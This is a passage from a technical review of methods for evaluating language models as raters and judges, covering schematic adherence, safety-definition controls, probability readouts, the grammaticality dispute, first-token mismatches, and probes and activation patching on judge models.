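An evaluator can look for silent failures without changing the instruction. When a model rates several criteria and then gives an overall verdict, for example, the evaluator can check whether the verdict follows from the ratings. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) call this schematic adherence in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*.

They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests on which a judge compares two responses. Their judges compared each pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, with five possible verdicts from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and then gave an overall verdict on the same scale. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts the overall verdict from the five others:

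overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

They also fitted a second regression with squares and products of the criteria, in case the judge combined them in a more complicated way. Schematic adherence is the share of the variance in the overall verdicts that the better of the two regressions explains.

| Judge | Unexplained variance |
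|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't follow the rubric. The figures alone can't establish this, because the prompt told the judges to decide how much each criterion should count for each request. A judge that follows this instruction will weight the criteria differently for a legal question and a poem, but the regression assumes the same weights for every request.

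This can leave much of the variance unexplained. Suppose the five criteria are unrelated and equally variable, and a judge bases each overall verdict on the one criterion that matters most for the request, choosing each criterion equally often. Every coefficient is then 0.2, and the regression explains 5 × 0.2² = 20% of the variance. The other 80% is unexplained, even though the judge did exactly what the prompt asked. In practice the criteria overlap, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it unless the judge treats them as interchangeable.

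Unreadable answers may have added to the problem, since the researchers counted a missing verdict as a tie. In the two setups without reasoning, they couldn't read about 13% and 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts on the criteria, compared with 0.06% for GPT-4o mini. If only some of the verdicts in a reply were unreadable, these ties would weaken the relation between the criteria and the overall verdict.

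A judge can also score high on adherence without rating carefully. If it formed a single impression and copied it into all six verdicts, it would have no unexplained variance despite ignoring the instruction to keep the criteria apart. Feuer and colleagues also found signs of this, with rank correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria. The measure is therefore best for finding judges to examine more closely, for example by changing the instruction.

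### Judges that keep their own standards

Many of these tests use strange instructions, and it is reasonable to object to that. Users don't ordinarily ask for wrong answers, and developers train models to avoid giving them. A model that won't call a glowing review negative may still apply a normal rating scale exactly as described. To answer this objection, an evaluator has to show that the model can follow an equally strange instruction that doesn't conflict with its habits.

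Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) included this control in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They asked 13 models to classify user requests as safe or unsafe under a written definition, which listed five kinds of content, including violence and sexual content, and treated neutral information about most of them as safe. They then changed the definition in ways that a company or country might want. One variant made any mention of self-harm safe and any sexual content unsafe. A stricter variant made even requests for neutral information about the five topics unsafe, such as a request for resources on self-harm.

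Removing the definition changed average accuracy by no more than 0.02, which could mean that the judges had read it and already agreed with it. But tests with changed definitions showed that the judges relied mainly on their own standards. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, they changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, although the new definitions required them to change more than 15%. Unreadable answers can't explain this gap, because the researchers used only evaluations with fewer than 2% invalid outputs.

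The first control was an absurd rule under which any mention of a ball sport is unsafe and everything else is safe. Most judges applied it with more than 95% accuracy to 240 conversations about ball sports, other sports and unrelated topics. These judges could therefore follow a definition of "unsafe" that was very unlikely to have appeared in their training.

The researchers then applied the sports rule to the ordinary requests, some of which were dangerous but none of which mentioned sport. Most judges correctly called them all safe. The Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, got between 15% and 45% wrong. Some of this resistance may be intentional, because a developer may not want one sentence in a prompt to make a model treat dangerous requests as harmless. Such resistance is still a failure to follow the rating instructions, but it differs from a failure to understand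 them.

The second control kept the changed definitions but removed the idea of safety by having the judges sort the same requests into categories 1 and 2. They changed their verdicts more than twice as often as before, though still less often than the rules required. Under the first variant, their balanced accuracy, which gives both categories equal weight, rose from 57.5% to 68.1%. That matched their accuracy under the original definition, so they could apply the new rule about as well as the old one once the word "unsafe" was gone.

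The second control worked less well for the stricter variant. Balanced accuracy rose only from 54.1% to 55.9%, and when the judges classified the model's response to each request instead, balanced accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4%. The rate of changed verdicts includes wrong changes as well as right ones, so evaluators need to report accuracy under the new instruction too.

Alloula and colleagues found no consistent relation between how accurately a judge matched people's verdicts under the original definition and how readily it changed its own verdicts under a new one. Judges that adapted to one variant of the definition tended to adapt to the other, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.65.

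These controls show that strangeness alone wasn't the obstacle for most of the safety judges. A similar control for the Qwen models would state the correct label in the prompt and ask only for its opposite. If a small model can do that, it understands "opposite", and its failure on the full task comes from the conflict with its usual answer or from having to judge and reverse in one step.

Even with such controls, a model's failure to follow instructions that conflict with its habits doesn't show that it ignores instructions that agree with them. For word ratings, a milder change of instructions would be more informative. An evaluator could ask for ratings of concreteness and then of familiarity, using the same words and scale, and compare both sets with human norms for both properties. Neither request is strange or asks for anything the model has learned to avoid. If the familiarity ratings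 still correlate better with the human norms for concreteness than with those for familiarity, the model has applied the wrong criterion.

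## Do a model's probabilities reveal judgment that its answers hide?

An evaluator can calculate a score from a model's token probabilities instead of its written answer. This score is called a probability readout. A model that answers "3" for every word may still give "1" a higher probability for "justice" than for "blackbird". Some readouts don't use the rating instructions, while others keep them and remove only the need to write an allowed answer.

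### Three readouts

To compare two sentences, an evaluator runs each one through the model and multiplies together the probabilities the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Sentence | The | keys | are / is | here | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys are here | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.0000005 |
| The keys is here | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00000005 |

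The grammatical sentence is ten times as probable as the other, so the model passes. Two sentences that differ only in the feature under test are called a minimal pair. Because sentence probabilities are tiny, researchers usually work with their logarithms. They also use surprisal, the negative logarithm, which is higher for less probable text.

Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences doesn't require it to follow instructions. The model receives no request and writes no answer, so the method suits base models. But the evaluator has already isolated the property being tested by choosing two sentences that differ only in whether the verb agrees with its subject. Isolating a property that people rate, such as concreteness, is much harder. "You can touch a blackbird" and "You can touch justice" differ in how concrete the noun is, but also in how common it is. The comparison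 also gives a preference between two sentences rather than a score from 1 to 5.

In a yes-or-no readout, researchers ask the model a question, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and compare the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next token.

| Sentence | "Yes" | "No" | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys are here | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| The keys is here | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.80 |

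If the evaluator takes the more probable word as the answer, the model calls both sentences grammatical and is right about one. If the evaluator instead compares the share of "yes" between the two sentences, as White and Arase did, the model passes.

For a scale, the evaluator can multiply each point by its probability and add up the results. G-Eval, a method from 2023 for grading machine-written text, does this:

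rating = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

| Word | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most probable | Weighted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| justice | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.76 |
| mercy | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.61 |

A model would normally write "1" for both words, but the weighted ratings put them in order. This could help when a model gives nearly every item the same number, as many models did in Ivanova and colleagues' work. But a weighted rating can also mislead, because a model that gives half its probability to 1 and half to 5 gets a 3, the same as a model that puts all its probability on 3.

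The readouts differ in which of the five steps of rating they leave to the model.

| Readout | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|
| Written rating | Recognise the request, find the criterion, judge, map the judgment to the scale, write an allowed answer |
| Weighted rating | All of these except writing the answer |
| Yes or no | Recognise the request, find the criterion, judge, connect the judgment with "yes" or "no" |
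| Sentence comparison | Judge |

If a model reads the scale backwards, its probability-weighted rating will be backwards too. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, a 2026 paper, extends probability comparisons from pairs of sentences to ordinal scales, but a scale has to be described to the model, so the results depend on the prompt again.

### The dispute over grammaticality

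Linguists have argued most about sentence comparison. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT whether 80 sentences were grammatically correct in English, repeating the question ten times for each sentence. The sentences covered eight phenomena, such as the order of adverbs. Half of them were grammatical, so we can calculate the accuracy on each half, shown in the last two columns, from the share of "yes" answers and the overall accuracy.

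| Model | "Yes" answers | Accuracy | Grammatical sentences | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 60% | 59% | 69% | 49% |
| text-davinci-003 | 89% | 56% | 95% | 17% |
| ChatGPT | 75% | 57% | 82% | 32% |

The models also changed their answers, giving the less frequent one an average of 1.84 times in ten, compared with about 3.8 for coin tosses. Eighty people did about as well as the models on the grammatical sentences and far better on the ungrammatical ones. The researchers excluded another 14 people who failed simple attention checks.

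The bias toward "yes" explains only part of the low accuracy. Dentella and colleagues also calculated d′, which measures how well a rater can tell two kinds of item apart, regardless of how readily the rater says "yes". A value of 0 means no ability, and the models averaged 0.63. Under the usual assumptions, a rater with this d′ and no bias would get about 62% right, only about five points more than the models did.

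Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that asking a model whether a sentence is "grammatically correct" also tests whether it knows what that phrase means. They paired each of the 80 sentences with one that differed only in the feature under test, then checked which of the two had the higher probability. Accuracy was at or near 100% for every phenomenon except clauses nested inside other clauses, which people judged correctly only 47% of the time.

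The size of the difference in probability also tracked people's judgments. The less surprising a sentence was compared with its counterpart, the more people had accepted it as grammatical, with a correlation of −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003. This is informative because some of the original test's labels are debatable. For instance, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the test counts as ungrammatical.

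Hu and colleagues also repeated the original test with the full instruction people had seen, which asked for "C" if the sentence was correct and "N" if it wasn't. The models had previously answered in their own words. With the new prompt, text-davinci-003 lost its bias toward "yes", but its accuracy stayed near 50%. The bias evidently depended on how the researchers asked, yet removing it did not make the model's answers reflect the distinctions its probabilities showed. The newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people on the same prompt.

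The original researchers objected to how the answers had been scored. One reply, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", counted as a correct "C". Another, a sentence about a lesson on the Civil War, contained neither letter and was left out. If all such replies count as wrong, people beat both davinci models, as in the original test. The objection is fair, since a sentence that ends in "C" may not be a judgment, but it applies only to the written answers, not to the probability comparison. The researchers also pointed out that the test sentences were online by the time the newer models took the test, which could have helped those models.

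### Do the two methods measure the same ability?

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) raised a more fundamental objection in *Reply to Hu et al*. They argued that the comparison held people and models to different standards, because people had judged one sentence at a time while the models got credit for ranking two. If probability reflects grammaticality, they reasoned, a probability threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Even the best threshold classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, about the same as the models' original answers.

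Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) responded with a theory in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* They assume that the probability of a sentence depends on how likely anyone is to express its message and on whether the sentence contains an error. In simplified form:

log P(grammatical sentence) ≈ log P(message)

log P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ log P(message) + log(cost of the error)

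The cost is a number well below 1, so its logarithm is negative. When both sentences express the same message, subtracting one line from the other removes the message and leaves only the error. When the messages differ, nothing cancels. Suppose an error makes any sentence 100 times less probable:

| Message | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
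| Rare | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |

The grammatical sentence is more probable in both pairs, but no threshold sorts all four sentences correctly, because the rare grammatical sentence is less probable than the common ungrammatical one. This happens with real models such as GPT-2, which gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon.

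The theory predicts that models will do well on matched pairs and worse on unmatched sentences. GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 80% of matched pairs. For unmatched sentences, the researchers calculated the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. That chance never exceeded 75%, even after corrections for length and word frequency. Both figures are shares of correctly ordered pairs, so they can be compared directly. Matching helped, but by less than the figures of "near 100%" and "60%" in the original dispute suggest.

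If the theory is right, the missing threshold doesn't show whether models have grammatical knowledge. The critics had offered another explanation for the models' success on minimal pairs: well-formed sentences are more common in the training data. White and Arase have evidence against a crude version of this explanation. They replaced the content words in minimal pairs with rarer ones until 86% of the neighbouring word combinations they checked, such as a verb and its object, did not occur in a large corpus of American English, compared with 9% in the original pairs. Average accuracy fell only from 79.7% to 76.0%. The models' training data may contain some of the combinations that the corpus lacks, but familiar phrases can't explain most of the success.

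The critics have a stronger argument about the help that a pair provides. By constructing the pair, the researcher in effect shows the model which feature matters, whereas people can find the error in a single sentence without this help. Success on pairs therefore shows that a model is sensitive to an error, but not that it can apply the concept of grammaticality to a single sentence, as a rating requires. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) suggests that the limitation comes partly from using probabilities to measure the model's judgment, because a probe trained on a model's internal activations did better than probabilities on unpaired sentences too.

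They also argue that a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't, so it makes no sense to ask which of two sentences is more grammatical. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a survey of the field, responds that the strength of a preference can still reveal graded knowledge that matches human judgments. Most ratings measure properties that come in degrees, such as concreteness or essay quality, so this objection matters less for them than for grammar.

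### From predicting a word to answering a question

The 2024 exchange built on earlier work by Hu and Levy, who tested six models, three from OpenAI's GPT-3 family and three Flan-T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters. They used four tasks that move step by step away from ordinary prediction:

- predicting the last word of a text
- choosing between two last words, such as "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the"
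- judging whether a single sentence is good English
- choosing the better of two sentences

For each task, researchers compared a direct probability measurement with three prompts that asked about the text. The direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. The prompted results correlated more weakly with the direct ones as the task or prompt became less like plain word prediction. Models also did better when they chose between two sentences than when they judged one.

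The single-sentence task was hard partly because of how the researchers scored it. The model had to favour "yes" for a grammatical sentence and "no" for an ungrammatical one, so any bias towards "yes" lowered its score. Comparing the probabilities of the two sentences directly avoids this bias. Asking the model to choose between two sentences is a fairer test, because the researchers presented the options in both orders and averaged the results. Sentence probabilities still gave better results than this test in English. In a small test in Chinese, however, text-davinci-003 scored only about 60% by sentence probability and about 80% when asked to choose. One possible reason is that a model developed mainly for English handles a single Chinese sentence poorly without other Chinese text around it.

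Hu and Levy proposed that a model's probabilities for sentences correspond to its competence and its answers to its performance. This fits a small model that does well when pairs are scored by probability but fails when asked about them. It fits larger models less well. Song found that models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when scored by probability, but larger ones did better when asked. If answers only imperfectly reflected what the probabilities contain, they should not be more accurate than the probabilities. The two methods also agreed only weakly on individual pairs, with a kappa of about 0.25, although both were usually right. Song concludes that the knowledge models use to answer questions about language is real but distinct from the knowledge they use to produce it.

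White and Arase found a case in which a yes-or-no question revealed more of the models' knowledge than sentence probabilities did. They used sentence pairs to test whether six base models knew which verbs can drop their object, as in "She is eating." With common verbs, the models got 67% of the pairs right by sentence probability and 87% with the yes-or-no question. With rare verbs, the yes-or-no score fell by 14 points and the sentence-probability score by less than 2. An evaluator with only the sentence probabilities would have concluded that rare verbs make little difference, but those probabilities didn't show much of what the models knew about common verbs.

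### Plausibility in base and tuned models

Grammar may be a special case, since models learn it from the form of sentences. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) tested knowledge of the world instead, using pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", where both events are possible but one is less likely. They compared the base and tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, all with 7 billion parameters, using sentence probabilities and four prompts, one of which asked for a rating from 1 to 7.

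The table shows how often Mistral favoured the more plausible sentence when both participants in the event were people. Human ratings were higher for the more plausible sentence in 95% of the pairs.

| Method | Base | Tuned | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare sentence probabilities | 82% | 73% | 50% |
| Choose sentence 1 or 2 | 63% | 84% | 50% |
| Answer yes or no, with a definition of plausibility | 50% | 50% | 50% |
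| Rate each sentence from 1 to 7 | 46% | 61% | 43% |
| Answer yes or no, both sentences must be right | 14% | 46% | 25% |

Random ratings score below 50% because they are sometimes tied. The base model's ratings were therefore barely better than random, although its probabilities separated the same sentences well.

The tuned model did best when asked to choose between two sentences, scoring 11 points above its sentence probabilities and about level with the base model's probabilities. The knowledge had apparently survived tuning, but tuning had made it harder to detect in the probabilities of bare sentences. It was hard to predict which prompt would work, though. The one that worked for Mistral failed for Falcon and MPT, whose base and tuned versions scored at chance on every prompt, even though their sentence probabilities were right for 71% to 79% of the same pairs. Kauf and colleagues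 therefore call probabilities the more dependable measure, while conceding that a prompt designed for a particular model may do better. They tested only models with up to 7 billion parameters, the range in which asking works worst.

Tuning usually lowered the plausibility scores based on probabilities a little or left them unchanged. Its effect on grammar varied more between models. In White and Arase's tests, Gemma 4 31B's sentence probabilities became far less accurate, but Qwen2.5 72B lost only about one point and Llama 3.1 70B improved slightly. An evaluator can't assume that tuning has left a model's sentence probabilities intact, or that it has made them useless.

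#### Which words to measure

A second experiment by Kauf and colleagues shows that a result can depend on which part of the text the evaluator measures. "The girl had a little beak" is odd by itself, but makes sense if the previous sentence says that she dressed up as a canary. In 90% to 99% of cases, the models gave "beak" a higher probability after this explanation than after an unrelated remark about a child. For the whole sentence, which continued with "and a bright yellow tail", the figure was only 76% to 84%. The later words dilute the difference that the evaluator wants to measure, because a yellow tail is no longer surprising after "beak", whichever sentence came first.

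### What else changes the probabilities

Probability measures how likely a text is to occur, and many things besides the quality under test affect that. Length is the simplest. If every token has a probability of 0.1, a five-token sentence has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a ten-token sentence 1 in 10 billion. Taking the average logarithm per token removes this difference. Another correction also subtracts how common each token is in general:

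score = average of [log P(token given the words before it) − log P(token)]

A rare word then lowers the score only if it is less likely in its context than it is overall. In the tests by Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, this score and the average logarithm separated unmatched sentences best, though still poorly.

In a minimal pair, most of these influences cancel because the two sentences share nearly all their words. In White and Arase's newly written pairs, the base models' accuracy was only about 1.5 points lower on average with very rare words than with common ones. But it fell by 14 points on the set that tests which verbs can form a passive, where a model has to know that people can lug something but can't loll it. Results for one grammatical rule may therefore not carry over to others. Chen and Jumelet's comparison, for instance, covers 101 languages but provides evidence only about agreement,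 which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) says current models already handle well.

A model's probabilities can also mislead about plausibility because people tend to write about what is new or unusual and leave out what everybody knows. An ordinary event may therefore appear in text less often than a strange one, and even a model that predicts text perfectly would then give a misleading estimate of how often the event happens.

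Competing wordings cause trouble even when the answer is a single word. "Paris" and "PARIS" are the same answer, but a model divides its probability between them, as *Extending Minimal Pairs* explains. The same can happen with ratings:

| Rating | As a digit | As a word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

An evaluator who looks only at the digits will record a 3, although the model gives more probability to 4. White and Arase reduced this problem for their yes-or-no question by adding up the probabilities of the single-token forms of each answer.

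### When the first token and the written answer differ

Yes-or-no readouts and weighted ratings usually look at the first token of the reply. Tuned models often start with something else. Suppose a model has to choose between options A, B and C, and its first token has these probabilities:

| "My" | "I" | "A" | "B" | "C" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

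A is the most probable of the letters, so the readout records A. But if the software picks "My", the model may go on to write "My answer is C", and if it picks "I", the reply may be a refusal. The readout has turned a long answer or a refusal into a valid-looking choice based on 7% of the probability. Reporting the letters' combined probability would warn readers about this problem, much as a low valid-response rate does for written answers.

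*My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token choices with written answers to multiple-choice questions and found large mismatches between them in tuned models. The first-token choices were also more sensitive to prompt format and more biased towards particular options. The mismatch is especially worrying for sensitive topics, where models are likely to refuse. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers changed less than first-token choices did when the researchers altered the questions. The exception was Mistral, whose first-token choices matched its written answers and were about equally robust.

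One remedy, used by Song, is to add "My answer is" to the end of each prompt and read the probabilities after that, when an answer is the natural next word. This makes the probabilities more sensible, but it prevents the model from refusing or reasoning first, so the result may still differ from what the model would write on its own.

The mismatch also affects some evidence that models ignore instructions. Farajidizaji and Raina, for instance, reported failure rates based on next-token scores. The same models might have followed the instructions more or less often in written replies.

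### Models that return only text

Evaluators can't get the probabilities they need from many commercial models. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI stopped providing the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its GPT-3.5 models. In 2025, Song tested only open models because most commercial ones did not expose these probabilities. In the dispute over grammaticality, Hu and colleagues measured sentence probabilities for the davinci models but had only written answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so they could not check whether the newer models' probabilities had improved along with their answers.

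For ratings, an evaluator can ask the same question many times and average the answers. G-Eval did this with GPT-4, using 20 answers for each item. If the answers have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the average of 20 has a standard error of 0.18, larger than the difference between "justice" and "mercy" in the example. With 100 answers, the standard error falls to 0.08. The evaluator must also decide how to handle refusals and unreadable replies, which a readout restricted to the scale points leaves out.

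Comparing sentence probabilities is the only readout that needs no instructions, and sampling can't replace it. Even the short sentence "The keys are here", with its invented probability of 0.0000005, would appear only about once in two million samples. If a model returns only text, evaluators can still use sampling to estimate a weighted rating, but that rating depends on the model understanding the rating instructions.

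## Is there a judgment inside the model apart from the answer format?

A probability readout takes its numbers from the last stage of a model's computation, just before the model produces a word. Some researchers examine earlier stages. If a model writes "3" for every word but separates concrete words from abstract ones at an earlier stage, it has made the judgment but failed to turn it into a rating.

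### Reading and moving activations

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers in the list. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Gemma 3 27B, for example, has 62 layers and keeps 5,376 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

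A probe is a small formula that researchers train to read a quantity, such as a rating, from the activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a model writes "3" for both "justice" and "blackbird", and only two of its activations matter. They are 0.5 and 2.0 for "justice", and 2.0 and 0.5 for "blackbird". A probe that has learned the formula

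rating = 3 + first activation − second activation

gives 1.5 for "justice" and 4.5 for "blackbird".

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests whether it does. Researchers run the model on "blackbird", store some of its activations, and replace the corresponding ones with them while the model processes "justice". If the rating for "justice" then rises from 1 to 5, those activations help determine the rating.

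### Unstable ratings and three ways round them

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, first documented problems with written ratings. They took pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts from a collection in which GPT-4 had marked one response in each pair as better. Twelve models rated each response ten times, on scales from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 10.

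The ratings varied between runs. Even the steadiest models, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, gave their most frequent rating in only 70–80% of runs. Llama 8B and Prometheus 7B did so in 40–50%, although Prometheus, like Selene, was trained specifically as a judge. Some variation was inevitable because the software chose tokens partly at random. The ratings also clustered near the top of the scale. On the ten-point scale, the better responses often scored above 8, and some models gave even the worse ones an average between 7 and 8.

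Bunching produces ties. The table, calculated from the agreement rates with and without ties, shows how four of the models compared the two responses on the five-point scale.

| Model | Better response higher | Tie | Worse response higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.5% | 42.8% | 24.7% |
| Prometheus 7B | 20.6% | 60.3% | 19.1% |

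With ties excluded, Llama 3 70B agreed with GPT-4 on 87% of pairs, so its judgment was fairly good, though its coarse ratings hid this. The same calculation gives 57% for Llama 3 8B and 52% for Prometheus, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Ties alone therefore don't explain the low agreement of the smaller models.

The instructions may have added to the confusion on the ten-point scale. The published prompt describes ten levels of quality but asks for an integer between 1 and 5. If the models were given this prompt, average scores above 7 suggest that most of them followed the ten descriptions.

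Girrbach and colleagues then tried three readouts, which they call Latent Judges. The first is a probability-weighted rating, here on a scale from 0 to 10. The second is the probability of "yes" when the prompt asks whether a response is good. The third is a probe on the activations just before the model would write its rating. They tested these on ten benchmarks in which people or GPT-4 had preferred one of two responses. The table shows average accuracy, where guessing gets 50%.

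| Model | Written rating, 1–10 | Weighted rating | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Phi-4 14B | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |

Prometheus is the clearest case of a failure to follow instructions. Its accuracy of 0% is far below what guessing would give, so poor judgment alone can't explain it. Girrbach and colleagues report that Prometheus did not follow the two new prompts, apparently because its training as a judge had limited it to one format. But a probe on its activations did better than its written ratings.

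Qwen3 14B's weighted rating was less accurate than its written one. The researchers conclude that its probabilities are poorly calibrated, but tokenization may also be a cause. Qwen models split "10" into "1" and "0", so a readout that uses only the next token could count a rating of 10 as a 1. Qwen3 32B and Qwen2.5 72B, which split numbers the same way, also became less accurate with this readout, while Phi-4 and the two Llama-based models became more accurate.

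The readouts largely lost their advantage on benchmarks that measured correlation with scores from 1 to 5. Phi-4's written and weighted ratings both had an average correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.52 for the probability of "yes" and 0.46 for the probe. Girrbach and colleagues trained the probes to separate good responses from bad ones, which probably pushed their outputs towards the two extremes. Such a probe can rank two responses correctly and still be a poor measure of how good each one is.

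### What a probe may have learned from its labels

The probes had an advantage over the written ratings because they were trained on labelled examples. Some were trained on pairs ranked by GPT-4. Others were trained to separate the responses of strong models from those of weaker ones, and did almost as well, though they may partly detect how strong models write. Activations also contain so much information about a text that a probe could learn to judge it from the labels, even if the model had made no judgment of its own.

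In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) address this objection, which they trace to Hewitt and Liang (2019). They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B score 1,600 news summaries on four criteria, then trained simple probes on 1,280 of the summaries to predict the median rating of three experts. The table shows agreement with the experts on the other 320, measured by Krippendorff's alpha for ordered scales, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The scores are weighted ratings rounded to the nearest whole number.

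| Criterion | Gemma, score | Gemma, probe | Qwen, score | Qwen, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probe did better in seven of eight cases, although the gains for relevance were small enough to be noise. Three controls bear on whether the labels alone could explain this:

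- Haldar and colleagues trained another probe on the judge's own output, using the same expert ratings. Agreement improved but stayed below that of the probe on the activations, so calibrating the scores isn't enough to close the gap.
- They tried to predict the experts' ratings from surface statistics of the text. For fluency, this reached an alpha of at most 0.14, while even their weakest probe on activations reached 0.42.
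- They shuffled the labels before choosing which features of the activations to use. This left 2 to 5 features that seemed to track quality, compared with 42 to 87 for the real labels.

The controls make it unlikely that the probes learned only from simple properties of the text or from chance patterns, but they don't rule out a more complicated shortcut. The training and test sets contained summaries by the same 16 systems, and system identity accounts for up to 31% of the variation in expert ratings. A probe could therefore predict ratings better by recognising which system wrote a summary. Haldar and colleagues reply that such a probe would not need different features for each criterion, whereas features chosen for one criterion always predicted it better than features pooled from all four, though by small margins.

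Fluency has the widest gap, but it is a doubtful example of hidden judgment. The judges' instructions asked for text without formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lower case. A judge that marked them down for this was following its instructions, while the experts evidently applied a different standard. The probe succeeded because it had learned that standard from the experts' ratings, which the judge had never seen. Haldar and colleagues acknowledge that their rubric may have contributed to the disagreement. They also acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, so it can't show whether the judge uses the information the probe found when it produces a score.

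### Separating the evaluation from the answer

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used activation patching to find out what a model uses to judge. They started from the observation that the same model can give different verdicts in different answer formats. When Gemma 3 12B compared two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake, it rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, but both are hard to defend because people had judged the descriptions to be very similar.

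The researchers tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on five tasks. They posed each task both as a rating from 1 to 5 and as a question with fixed answers.

| Task | What the model judges | Fixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is a sentence grammatical? | Yes or no |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | Entailment, neutral or contradiction |
| STS-B | Do two sentences mean the same? | Yes or no |
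| Yelp | Is a review positive? | Yes or no |
| RewardBench | Is a response helpful? | Yes or no |

The researchers paired items with opposite correct answers, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence with the same number of tokens, and put both into the same prompt to find which parts of the model produce the difference between the two ratings. These parts are attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately. Testing every connection between them would take too long, since Gemma 3 12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections for the grammar task alone. The researchers therefore estimated each connection's effect by multiplying the difference between the sender's activations for the two items by the sensitivity of the rating to a change at the receiver.

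They checked the estimates by real patching. Starting from the bad item, they restored the activations of the good one along the most important connections and measured how much of the difference returned:

share recovered = (patched rating − bad item's rating) / (good item's rating − bad item's rating)

If the two ratings are 4.5 and 1.5 and patching raises the lower one to 4.2, the share of the difference recovered is 0.9. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, patching 200 or fewer connections recovered nearly all of the difference. Patching random connections recovered almost nothing. Two of the four exceptions were Gemma 3 12B's ratings of reviews and responses, where patching even 200 connections had hardly any effect.

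Feldhus and colleagues repeated the search on the questions with fixed answers and compared the two sets of connections. They call the overlap the Latent Evaluator and the remainder the Task Formatters. In Gemma 3 12B's grammar judgments, for example, 3 of the 17 attention heads they analysed belonged to both formats, 9 belonged only to the rating and 5 only to the yes-or-no answer. The parts specific to one format were mostly in the last layers, as expected if they turn a finished evaluation into an answer.

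#### Removing the shared part

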